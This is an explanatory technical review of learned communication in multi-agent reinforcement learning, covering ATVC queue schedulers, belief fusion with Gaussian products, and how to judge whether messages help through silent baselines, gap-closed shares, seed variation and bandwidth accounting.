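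L_PPO comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much one update can change the policy. The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected, and ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. In ATVC, ε is 0.3, so if an action has an advantage of 2 and an update makes it 1.5 times as probable, the objective counts only 1.3 × 2 = 2.6. Raising the probability by more than a factor of 1.3 therefore doesn't increase the objective. The squared term trains the value head.

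The first part of L_VAE is the reconstruction error, which measures how well the decoder predicts the true length rather than the reading. If the true length is 4 and the decoder gives it a probability of 0.6, the error is 0.51. At a probability of 0.1, the error is 2.30. The KL term keeps the combined belief close to the prior. The weight on this term affects whether the variances are accurate, as the earlier example with x = 1 showed, but Jia and colleagues don't report the weight they used.

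The threshold would block the gradient to the attention module, so training omits the threshold and uses Cao and Fleet's weighted product. This product includes every Gaussian and multiplies each one's precision by its attention weight. Gradients from both parts of the loss then reach the encoder and the attention module.

After training, the schedulers keep only the encoder, the attention module and the action head. They no longer need the value head or the decoder, so they never use the explicit prediction of the queue lengths to make routing decisions.

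### The experiment

The test used the same queue capacity and job rates as the first example, with an attention threshold of 0.3. Training lasted 300 iterations of 50 episodes each. The published settings don't include what share of readings are late or how late they are.

Two of the comparison methods, CommNet and BiCNet, are learned systems that use every message. CommNet averages hidden vectors. BiCNet, introduced by Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017) in *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets*, puts the agents in a fixed order and runs a recurrent network along it in both directions, so information from the first agent reaches the third through the second, and vice versa. The fixed order lets agents take on different roles, which can settle ties between equally good plans. BiCNet also gives every agent a shared observation besides its own view, which Jia and colleagues consider a limitation.

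Peng and colleagues tested BiCNet on StarCraft battles and on a game in which each agent sees one random number and has to output the sum of everyone's numbers.

| Test | No messages | CommNet | BiCNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 Marines against 5 Marines, win rate | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 15 Marines against 16 Marines, win rate | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 10 Marines against 13 Zerglings, win rate | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
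| Sum of 5 numbers, average error | 13.92 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Sum of 20 numbers, average error | 19.67 | 3.88 | 3.12 |

Each win rate comes from 100 games, so a difference of three points could easily be chance. BiCNet is therefore a reasonable baseline for ATVC, but not clearly stronger than CommNet. Jia and colleagues discuss ATOC and SchedNet, which also select messages, but did not test them.

In the queueing network, ATVC's reward at the end of training was only slightly higher than CommNet's and BiCNet's. Its attention module selected about 40% of the messages those two systems use.

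Jia and colleagues then varied ΔT and measured the share of jobs lost, averaged over 1,000 episodes. Every method lost more jobs as ΔT increased, but ATVC lost fewer than the others at the longer intervals. At ΔT = 1 it did about as well as a simple rule that always uses the true queue lengths.

They also moved the trained schedulers to larger networks without retraining them, adjusting the arrival rates to keep the servers 90% busy, and ATVC still worked well. How impressive this is depends on the layout, which the paper doesn't describe. If the schedulers and queues form a ring, each scheduler shares queues with exactly two others, as in training, so its surroundings barely change. If each scheduler gets two random queues in a large network with equally many schedulers and queues, it shares a queue with about four others on average. Counting its own, it would then have five beliefs to combine.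 If it weighted them equally, each weight would be 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the scheduler would be left with only the prior.

### Join-the-shortest-queue

The two remaining comparison methods use fixed rules, and their schedulers don't exchange messages. One sends jobs to random queues. The other, join-the-shortest-queue (JSQ), sends them to the shorter of the scheduler's two queues. Both have access to the true queue lengths.

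Van der Boor, Borst and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable load balancing in networked systems* that, with a single dispatcher and current information, JSQ produces the shortest and most balanced queues of any rule that doesn't use advance knowledge of how long jobs will take. Its drawback is that the dispatcher has to ask every server for its queue length. With N servers, a simple version requires 2N messages per job.

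Checking only two random queues takes four messages and gives much of the benefit of checking them all. Consider a very large system that is 90% busy and has no limit on queue length. The probability that a queue holds at least five jobs is about 0.9⁵ = 0.59 if jobs are assigned at random, but only about 0.9³¹ = 0.04 if each job joins the shorter of two random queues. This result inspired the two-queue limit in Jia and colleagues' model.

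Mitzenmacher, in *How Useful is Old Information?*, found that when queue information is old, JSQ can perform extremely poorly, while choosing the shorter of two random queues works well over a wide range of conditions. JSQ fails because of herding, in which many jobs go to the same short queue before anyone learns that it has filled up.

In the test of ATVC, JSQ also fails because it sends a scheduler's entire batch to one queue, while the learned policies can split it. Suppose all three queues are empty and each of the three schedulers holds six jobs. There are 18 jobs for 15 places, so the team must lose at least three. If every scheduler splits its batch evenly, which requires no information about the queues, each queue receives six jobs and the team loses exactly three. JSQ has perfect information, but the queues are tied, so each scheduler picks one at random. In seven cases out of nine,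 at least two schedulers pick the same queue and the team loses at least eight jobs.

ATVC's advantage over JSQ at long intervals is therefore weak evidence that communication helps. In *Learning Mean-Field Control for Delayed Information Load Balancing in Large Queuing Systems* (2022), Tahir, Cui and Koeppl, from the same group, trained schedulers that send each other no messages. The queues again had room for five jobs and a service rate of 1, and each scheduler could use two of them, but the networks had 100 to 1,000 queues. The learned policy was comparable to JSQ at a delay of 1 and lost fewer jobs once the delay exceeded 2, which is much the same pattern as ATVC's. However, these schedulers knew how many queues in the whole network had each length, which ATVC's schedulers do not know. The group later extended this approach to schedulers that interact only locally, in *Sparse Mean Field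 Load Balancing in Large Localized Queueing Systems* (2023).

The evaluation compares the system with two fixed rules, but not with a learned policy that has the same unreliable readings and no messages. A fairer fixed rule to compare against would be the Local Shortest Queue method of Vargaftik, Keslassy and Orda, in which each dispatcher applies JSQ to its own, possibly outdated record of the queues and updates the record only occasionally.

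### What the 40% measures

Several further weaknesses follow from the published equations and description. Jia and colleagues did not test how much they matter.

The schedulers send their Gaussians before the attention module selects any, so the 40% refers to the messages that receivers use. Six Gaussians still cross the network at every decision, as they would without selection. Jia and colleagues estimate that, even with selection, ATVC's computation grows with the square of the number of schedulers, while CommNet's grows in proportion to the number.

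The schedulers could send less data by exchanging scores first, after which only those with a high enough weight would send their Gaussians. Each sender can calculate its own score, uⱼ · g, because it depends only on the sender's Gaussian and on parameters that all schedulers share. If z has eight components, a Gaussian takes 16 numbers. Sending every score but only 40% of the Gaussians would take an average of 1 + 0.4 × 16 = 7.4 numbers per link. However, the schedulers would have to wait for a second exchange before acting.

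The 40% also implies that B's own belief competes with the messages in the softmax. If the softmax covered only B's two teammates, one of them would always have a weight of at least 0.5 and pass the threshold, so the share could never fall below 50%. B can therefore discard its own belief and rely on A's, although A sees only one of B's two queues.

With three competing beliefs, at least one always passes. If the 40% refers to all three, an average of 1.2 pass, so at least 80% of decisions use only one scheduler's belief and the prior. ATVC would then rarely combine evidence from different schedulers. If the 40% refers only to teammates' messages, each scheduler uses an average of 0.8 of them, so it could combine beliefs more often.

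### A different product at run time

During training, the weights sum to one, but at run time each selected Gaussian has a full weight of one. The table shows the effect, ignoring the prior, when all three Gaussians have a variance of 1.

| Attention weights | Gaussians selected | Variance in training | Variance at run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
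| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

With three equally weighted experts, the combined estimate therefore has a third of the variance at run time that it had in training. Deisenroth and Ng found the same difference between these two rules when they combined Gaussian processes. With unequal weights, the mean can also change. In the routing example above, the weighted product would give a mean of 3.07 and a variance of 1.16, while the product at run time gives a mean of 3.17 and a variance of 0.67.

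Training may make the overconfidence worse. Suppose three independent readings, each with a variance of 1, should give a combined variance of 0.33. Under the weighted rule, the encoders can reach that value only if each reports 0.33 instead of 1. The plain product used at run time then gives 0.11 instead of 0.33.

Jia and colleagues criticize DIAL for a similar inconsistency, training with continuous messages but running with discrete ones. In their own results, ATVC does well after training, which suggests that its mismatch isn't disastrous. A narrower distribution also makes z less noisy, which may help. If most decisions use only one Gaussian, the two rules usually give similar results.

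The mismatch complicates the comparison of rewards during training. If the schedulers also used the weighted product to choose actions then, their reward came from using all the messages and doesn't show how well they do with 40% of them. The results for different values of ΔT are better evidence, if those tests used the threshold.

One remedy would be to rescale the weights of the selected Gaussians so that they sum to one. The variance at run time would then be 1.00 in all three rows of the table. But when weights sum to one, independent readings can't combine into a more precise belief. Another option is to finish training with the threshold in place, so that the policy can adapt to the beliefs it will receive at run time.

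### What attention can learn from a Gaussian

The attention module is supposed to pick out reliable messages, but its only inputs are means and variances. The paper mentions neither a timestamp nor an encoder with memory. Without one of these, the encoder produces the same Gaussian for a current reading and an old reading of the same queue length, so the attention module can't distinguish them.

The module also scores each Gaussian separately, without comparing messages, and the softmax only rescales the scores. A disagreement between messages could reveal an old reading, but it doesn't affect the scores.

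The module can still learn something useful, because some readings may be more reliable on average than others, and a report of a nearly full queue may matter more for avoiding losses than a report of a half-empty one. It can also favour Gaussians with a small variance, but the product already gives those more influence.

A receiver in ATVC also can't weight messages by what it needs, as a receiver in TarMAC can, because ATVC's context vector is the same for every scheduler and every decision. Schedulers A, B and C in the three-scheduler network all receive the same three Gaussians, so they should all calculate the same weights. C would then give A's message the same weight as B does, even if the useful part is about queue 2, which C can't use.

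### Evidence that the schedulers infer the queues

Jia and colleagues say that ATVC can infer the true state of the queues. Their evidence is a heat map of the policy, which shows that schedulers send more jobs to the shorter of their two queues. A scheduler that used only its own readings would produce a similar map. The decoder could provide a more direct test, because it predicts the queue lengths. Comparing its error with and without teammates' messages, for both current and late readings, would show how much the messages help correct for late readings.

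It is also unclear which part of ATVC produces its small lead over CommNet and BiCNet. ATVC differs from both in its probabilistic encoder, its prediction of the true state, its product of experts and its attention, and Jia and colleagues did not test it with any of these parts removed. Predicting the state could account for the whole lead, since a similar training target made a large difference in BEPAL, even though BEPAL's messages have no variances.

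Multiplying all the Gaussians without attention would test how much selection helps. Keeping the selection but averaging the means of the selected Gaussians would test how much the product helps. Adding ATVC's decoder to CommNet during training would show whether predicting the state is enough on its own.

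## What a comparison with non-communicating agents shows

The most direct way to find out whether messages help a team is to train a second team without messages. This non-communicating baseline is matched if its policy has the same network, observations and training as the communicating policy. ATVC's evaluation had no matched baseline, so it can't show how much the schedulers gained from their messages.

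Each of the usual comparisons tests something different.

| Comparison | What it tests | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched silent policy | Whether messages raise the reward | The silent policy may have trained badly |
| Fixed rule | Whether the learned system beats a simple hand-written one | The two differ in much more than communication |
| Policy that always communicates | Whether choosing partners costs reward | Neither policy may need messages |
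| Full-observation policy, which gets all teammates' observations | How much better messages could still add | Larger inputs are harder to learn from |
| Trained team with zeroed or scrambled messages | Whether this team relies on its messages | The team has never seen such inputs |

### Removing messages after training

Replacing a trained team's messages with zeros takes less compute than training a team without communication, but it measures how much the team relies on its messages, not how much the channel improves its score. Suppose a team scores 90 points with its messages and 40 when every message is zero, while a team trained without messages scores 80. The first team relies on its messages for 50 points, but the channel adds only 10, because agents that never had one learn other ways to coordinate. For example, three schedulers that cannot communicate might each learn to favour a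 different queue.

The 50 points may not reflect what the messages contained. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that neural networks are very sensitive to changes in their inputs, so a network may fail when zeros replace its messages even if the messages never carried useful information. The MARL-CPC test has the same problem.

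Zeros can also be meaningful. If a message consists of a mean and the log of a variance, a message of zeros describes an empty queue with a variance of 1. In the routing example, scheduler B estimated that queue 2 held 3.17 jobs when it had A's message. Without the message, B should estimate 1.5 jobs with a variance of 2. If B instead multiplies in a message of zeros, it gets 0.5 with a variance of 0.67, so it is confident that the queue is nearly empty.

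Scrambling avoids unfamiliar inputs by giving each receiver a real message from another episode. But a receiver that has learned to rely on its teammates' messages will act on false information, and may do worse than if it had ignored the message. In a system where agents combine beliefs by multiplying Gaussians, the cleanest test is to leave out the sender's Gaussian. Even then, the receiver's belief is less certain without it, and the policy may have had little training on beliefs that uncertain.

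### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes what the receiver does. They show that agents can have positive signalling without positive listening.

In their test, two agents play a game with new random payoffs in every round. Both see the payoffs for every combination of actions, send each other one symbol, and then act at the same time. A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

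SC = Σ p(a, m) · log[p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))]

The table gives averages over ten training runs for games with two actions per agent.

| Training | Speaker consistency | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| Receivers get random symbols instead of the messages | 0.20 | 1.42 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 1.41 |

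Speaker consistency is the same in both rows, although no message reached any agent in the second. Those agents can't have learned to signal because it helped, so speaker consistency alone doesn't show that the agents in the first row are announcing their plans. Messages correlate with actions because both are calculated from a shared network. To choose an action, the network's last hidden layer has to separate situations that call for different actions, so any message calculated from that layer also correlates with the action.

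Lowe and colleagues test whether the receiver listens by holding the situation fixed, changing the message and measuring how the receiver's action probabilities respond. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. In 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games, the measure was within 2% of its value for a message that has no effect.

Comparing one agent's messages with the other's actions across many games can fail to show that the second agent is listening. Suppose the first agent always truthfully announces its action, and the second always picks the best response. If that response is action 1 in half the games and action 2 in the other half, the average correlation is zero, even though the second agent listens every time.

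In these games, unlike in the tasks of a cooperative team, the agents' interests overlap only partly and both agents already see all the payoffs, so messages can add little information. Still, many communicating agents compute messages and actions from shared layers, so they could show the same false sign of communication.

Lowe and colleagues recommend measuring how much messages improve performance by training each algorithm from scratch with and without the communication channel. A higher reward with the channel shows that the agents use it. If the rewards are equal, the agents may still be using the channel, because agents trained without it may have reached the same result through a learned convention.

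### The share of the gap closed

A gain of 100 points means little without knowing how much was possible. A silent policy and a full-observation policy provide a scale:

share of the gap closed = (score − silent floor) / (ceiling − silent floor)

A share of 0 means the team does no better than silent agents, and a share of 1 means it does as well as agents that receive all their teammates' observations.

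*HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports all the numbers this calculation requires. Its main task is a simulated attack on a company network, in which six learning attackers face five defenders with a fixed policy. The network has nine subnets of up to 16 computers each, and each attacker observes a grid with five numbers per computer, such as the level of access gained so far. An attacker knows very little at first, but it retains what it learns about each computer.

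HiComm lets an attacker request one entry from a teammate's grid:

1. The receiver's network turns its observation, and a record of which computers it knows about, into a query vector.
2. The receiver compares the query with a learned key for each subnet, using a dot product, and picks a subnet.
3. It scores its five teammates in a similar way, given that subnet, and picks one.
4. It sends the query and the choice of subnet to that teammate. The teammate compares the query with the computers it knows there and returns the address of the best match and its five numbers.

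Straight-through Gumbel-softmax lets gradients pass through the three choices. Making the choices one at a time requires 9 + 5 + 16 = 30 scores, whereas scoring every combination would require 720. An additional training loss steers requests towards entries that the sender knows more about than the receiver does.

Zhao and colleagues compare HiComm with two older methods. In CACOM, each agent broadcasts a short summary and then uses attention to tailor a message to each receiver. In T2MAC, agents send messages only to selected teammates, and the receiver weights each message by how informative it appears. The experiment uses two multi-agent versions of PPO. MAPPO trains with a central value network, while in IPPO each agent's value network receives only that agent's observations.

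| Method | IPPO reward | Gap closed | MAPPO reward | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | 1,436 | 0% | 990 | 0% |
| CACOM | 1,517 | 25% | 1,692 | 63% |
| T2MAC | 1,623 | 57% | 1,554 | 50% |
| HiComm | 1,527 | 28% | 1,941 | 85% |
| All teammates' observations | 1,763 | 100% | 2,110 | 100% |

Under MAPPO, HiComm closes 85% of the gap, (1,941 − 990) / (2,110 − 990), far more than the other methods. Under IPPO it closes 28%, about half as much as T2MAC.

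MAPPO training failed to find a policy worth 1,436 for the silent agents, even though they have the same observations at run time as under the other algorithm, which found one. Zhao and colleagues consider the MAPPO result the clearest demonstration of HiComm's advantage because the low floor leaves more room for improvement. Measured against a floor of 1,436, however, HiComm's gain falls from 951 to 505, which is 75% of the remaining gap, and T2MAC's share falls from 50% to 18%. Some of HiComm's gain may therefore come from messages that help the agents learn, which is useful but may have nothing to do with missing information.

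The choice of learning algorithm also matters in the StarCraft tests. In battles between teams of five Protoss units, IPPO agents scored 14.5 without messages and 16.3 with HiComm. QMIX agents also scored 16.3, but without messages.

The share of the gap that HiComm closes also depends on what the researchers count. A complete attack ends in an "Impact", which disrupts a service on a computer that the attackers fully control. Over 100 episodes with MAPPO, silent attackers achieved 232 Impacts, HiComm's attackers 246, and fully informed attackers 497. By this measure, HiComm closes 5% of the gap with MAPPO and 3% with IPPO. Its MAPPO agents attempted an Impact 78,216 times, while the silent team attempted 30,287. The reward also includes lesser damage, such as failed connections for ordinary users, so HiComm's attackers seem to have improved at causing disruption but hardly at completing attacks.

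In *s³* (2026), by contrast, a measure of behaviour supports the explanation that messages pool information. Teams of four agents explored rooms, and those that communicated succeeded more often than a control group with messaging disabled. They also revisited each other's rooms nearly half as often.

### Floors and ceilings that mislead

Many communicating systems train with additional targets, such as predicting the hidden state. If the non-communicating baseline trains without these targets, the measured benefit of communication also includes whatever the targets contribute.

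*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects. Four agents with narrow views have to catch two prey on an 18 × 18 grid. During training, they also learn to describe what they see in a very simple language, with phrases such as "Prey North". A fixed set of rules supplies the correct descriptions. The agents then write their messages in this language.

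The communicating team did better than silent agents given the same language training, and those did better than silent agents without it. Training agents to describe the scene therefore helped even when no other agent received the description. The fair estimate of what messages add is the difference between the communicating team and the silent agents with language training.

In the experiment by Toquebiau and colleagues, agents that sent their raw observations did worse than agents that sent descriptions, whether or not the describing agents had language training, although the raw observations contained at least as much information. They suggest that uncompressed messages are harder to learn from. The performance of a full-observation policy is therefore only an estimate of what is achievable, not an upper limit, and a good communication method can close more than 100% of the gap between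 non-communicating agents and that policy.

*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is more extreme with language models. A model with broad context sends a short message to another that has to take the next step. With one pair of Qwen models, messages raised accuracy from 0.633 to 0.775 on ContextBench, a coding benchmark, but lowered it from 0.889 to 0.653 on ToolSandbox, which tests tool use. Giving the receiver the sender's full context reduced its ContextBench accuracy to 0.294. Because this "ceiling" is below the score without messages, the formula gives a share of −42% even though messages clearly improved accuracy. The receiver matters too, since gpt-4o-mini improved from 0.803 to 1.000 on ToolSandbox with messages from a different sender.

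### Tasks in which silence is enough

A method can appear valuable or useless depending on the task. Pina and colleagues show this with MARC in a game where four agents chase two moving prey on a 7 × 7 grid. Catching a prey takes two agents and earns the team 20 points. If an agent tries alone, the team loses 2, 3 or 4 points, depending on the version of the game.

Silent agents could also solve the task with the 2-point penalty, but they failed with the higher penalties, while MARC and CommNet succeeded. TarMAC and MASIA failed there too, although their agents exchange messages. A researcher who tested only TarMAC might have concluded that messages don't help when the penalty is higher.

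Missing information may not fully explain why the silent agents failed. Counting only the current attempt, trying to catch a prey brings a positive average reward if the chance that a teammate joins in is above 2/22 = 9% in the mildest version, and above 4/24 = 17% in the harshest. Trained silent agents could probably exceed those thresholds by staying close together. Early in training, however, agents move almost at random and rarely arrive together, so they may learn from the penalties to avoid the prey before they discover that hunting in pairs is rewarded.

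Many papers on communication use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. On the map 3s_vs_5z, MARC helped QMIX agents learn sooner but did little for agents trained with VDN, a simpler algorithm that adds up the agents' individual values.

*SMACv2* (2022) reports a test on the original maps in which policies were trained with only two inputs, the agent's identity and the current time step. On the easy maps they did as well as policies with normal observations, and on some of the hard ones they still won a fair number of battles. These agents can't see the enemy, so they must be following a memorized sequence of actions, which can win repeatedly because the battles vary so little. On such maps, even an agent's own observations help little, so a good message can add almost nothing.

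The SMACv2 benchmark removes this shortcut by randomizing each team's starting positions and unit types. It also gives units their true sight and attack ranges. *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation* (2023) uses SMACv2 without the random teams, on the grounds that agents would struggle to develop stable communication if the team kept changing. This removes unit types from the things teammates might need to tell each other.

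Even on SMACv2, messages can raise reward only moderately. In tests by Zhao and colleagues with IPPO and MAPPO, agents that did not communicate earned 80 to 85% of the reward that agents with full observation did. HiComm closed 62 to 73% of the remaining gap, a gain of about two points on a scale of roughly 20.

*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) uses MessySMAC, a variant of SMAC that adds random errors to observations on the original maps. Neither version of SMAC does this, so MessySMAC is a better test for methods meant to combine unreliable readings. The map 1o_2r_vs_4r tests a different use of messages. The units start at random points and only the overseer knows where the enemy is, so it has something useful to tell the others.

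### How many bits a belief is worth

*Measuring the Value of Communication in Multi-Agent Tracking Under Finite-Rate Belief Sharing* (Dehghani, Lübke and colleagues, 2026) removes learning from the comparison. Three fixed sensors measure the distance and direction of a moving target. Each runs a Kalman filter, rounds its estimate to a few bits and broadcasts it every second. All three then combine the rounded estimates by covariance intersection. The floor for each sensor's accuracy is what it achieves alone, and the ceiling is what a central computer achieves with all the raw measurements.

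The table gives the root-mean-square error over 100 simulated runs. The shares of the gap are calculated from the published results using squared errors. Sensor 1 tracks the target best on its own, and sensor 3 worst.

| Bits per second from each sensor | Error of the combined estimate | Gap closed, sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 13.93 m | −474% | −281% | −113% |
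| 8 | 8.00 m | −51% | 0% | 44% |
| 12 | 6.35 m | 26% | 51% | 73% |
| 16 | 6.00 m | 42% | 61% | 78% |
| 32 | 5.93 m | 45% | 63% | 79% |

At 8 bits per second, the same messages help the weakest sensor, hurt the best one and make no difference to the third. A team average would not show these differences.

The lowest rate does so much damage because it allows only one bit for each of the four numbers in an estimate (two for position, two for velocity). The sender can report only that a number is two standard deviations above or below its predicted value, even when the prediction was almost exactly right. Each sensor also replaces its own precise estimate with the rounded version before combining estimates. Pynadath and Tambe's argument that free messages can't reduce the best achievable reward still holds, because a sensor could ignore them. However, this fusion rule doesn't allow sensors to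 ignore messages.

Increasing message precision beyond about 16 bits brings almost no further benefit. Most of the remaining gap arises because covariance intersection is conservative, so a better way of combining the estimates would help more than a faster channel. The useful rates would differ for other sensors and targets. Sharing becomes more valuable as the target moves away from the sensors, because each sensor's own estimate gets worse.

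### Seeds, tuning and network size

Two training runs of the same method can produce very different policies because each starts from a different random seed. Testing one trained team over 1,000 episodes measures that team precisely but doesn't show how the next run would turn out. Suppose final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points. With five runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 6 · √(2/5) = 3.8 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be due to chance. With 20 runs per method, the standard error falls to 1.9 points.

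The number of runs varies widely between studies. Toquebiau and colleagues used seven runs and *s³* used six, while the MessySMAC experiments used at least 20, with 95% confidence intervals. Kaman's non-communicating baseline uses a single seed. Zhao and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor error bars. In their football task, HiComm raised the win rate under IPPO from 50% to 56%, two thirds of the way to the ceiling of 59%. Each rate comes from 32 games, so the improvement is two extra wins.

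One of the HiComm experiments suggests that the variation may be large. It added a tiny network that re-encoded the five numbers in each HiComm reply, which should lose little information. The reward under IPPO fell from 1,527 to 844, far below the 1,436 that silent agents earned. Either training is extremely sensitive to small changes or the scores vary greatly from run to run. In either case, the 91-point difference between HiComm and silence is weak evidence.

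Tuning can also create an advantage. If a researcher tries ten equally good settings of a new method and keeps the best result, luck alone raises the score by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or roughly 4 points in the example with five runs. A baseline tested with only one setting does not get this increase. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of trials and then test the chosen settings with new seeds.

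Zhao and colleagues trained all their methods for the same number of steps, but T2MAC and CACOM used settings from their original tests on other tasks. In the protoss battles under QMIX, T2MAC scored 14.1 and CACOM 14.5, compared with 16.3 for agents that did not communicate. The two methods may harm performance in these battles, or they may have needed new settings.

Communication also adds encoders and attention layers to the network, and a larger network may do better even if the messages are useless. In HiComm's silent baseline, the policy keeps its message inputs but always receives zeros, during and after training. This keeps the policy network the same size, but the baseline lacks the networks that choose and answer queries. A stricter baseline would keep those networks too and let each agent query its own observation.

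### Counting the bandwidth

HiComm's savings depend on whether queries count as communication. In the network attack task under IPPO, Zhao and colleagues report 8.4 kilobytes per receiver per episode, against 41.3 for CACOM, 143.8 for T2MAC and 8,421 for full observation. Over 500 steps, 8.4 kilobytes is about 17 bytes per step, roughly the size of the reply, so the total apparently leaves out the query. If each query had 16 numbers of four bytes each, queries would add 32 kilobytes per episode and bring HiComm's total to about 40, almost the same as CACOM's.

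The tracking study has a similar gap. Its rates cover only the rounded estimate, but each message also includes a covariance matrix with ten different entries. At 32 bits per entry, the matrix would add 320 bits to a 12-bit message. Receivers would also need the sender's own prediction, because the rounded numbers describe a correction to it.

Counting numbers instead of bits can also understate a saving. Toquebiau and colleagues report that their agents send 1.19 words per message on average, while the methods they compare against send two or four decimal numbers. A word from a vocabulary of 16 takes four bits and a decimal number usually takes 32, so the saving in bits may be much larger than the difference in counts. Wittner calls for standardized benchmarks of such system-level overhead.
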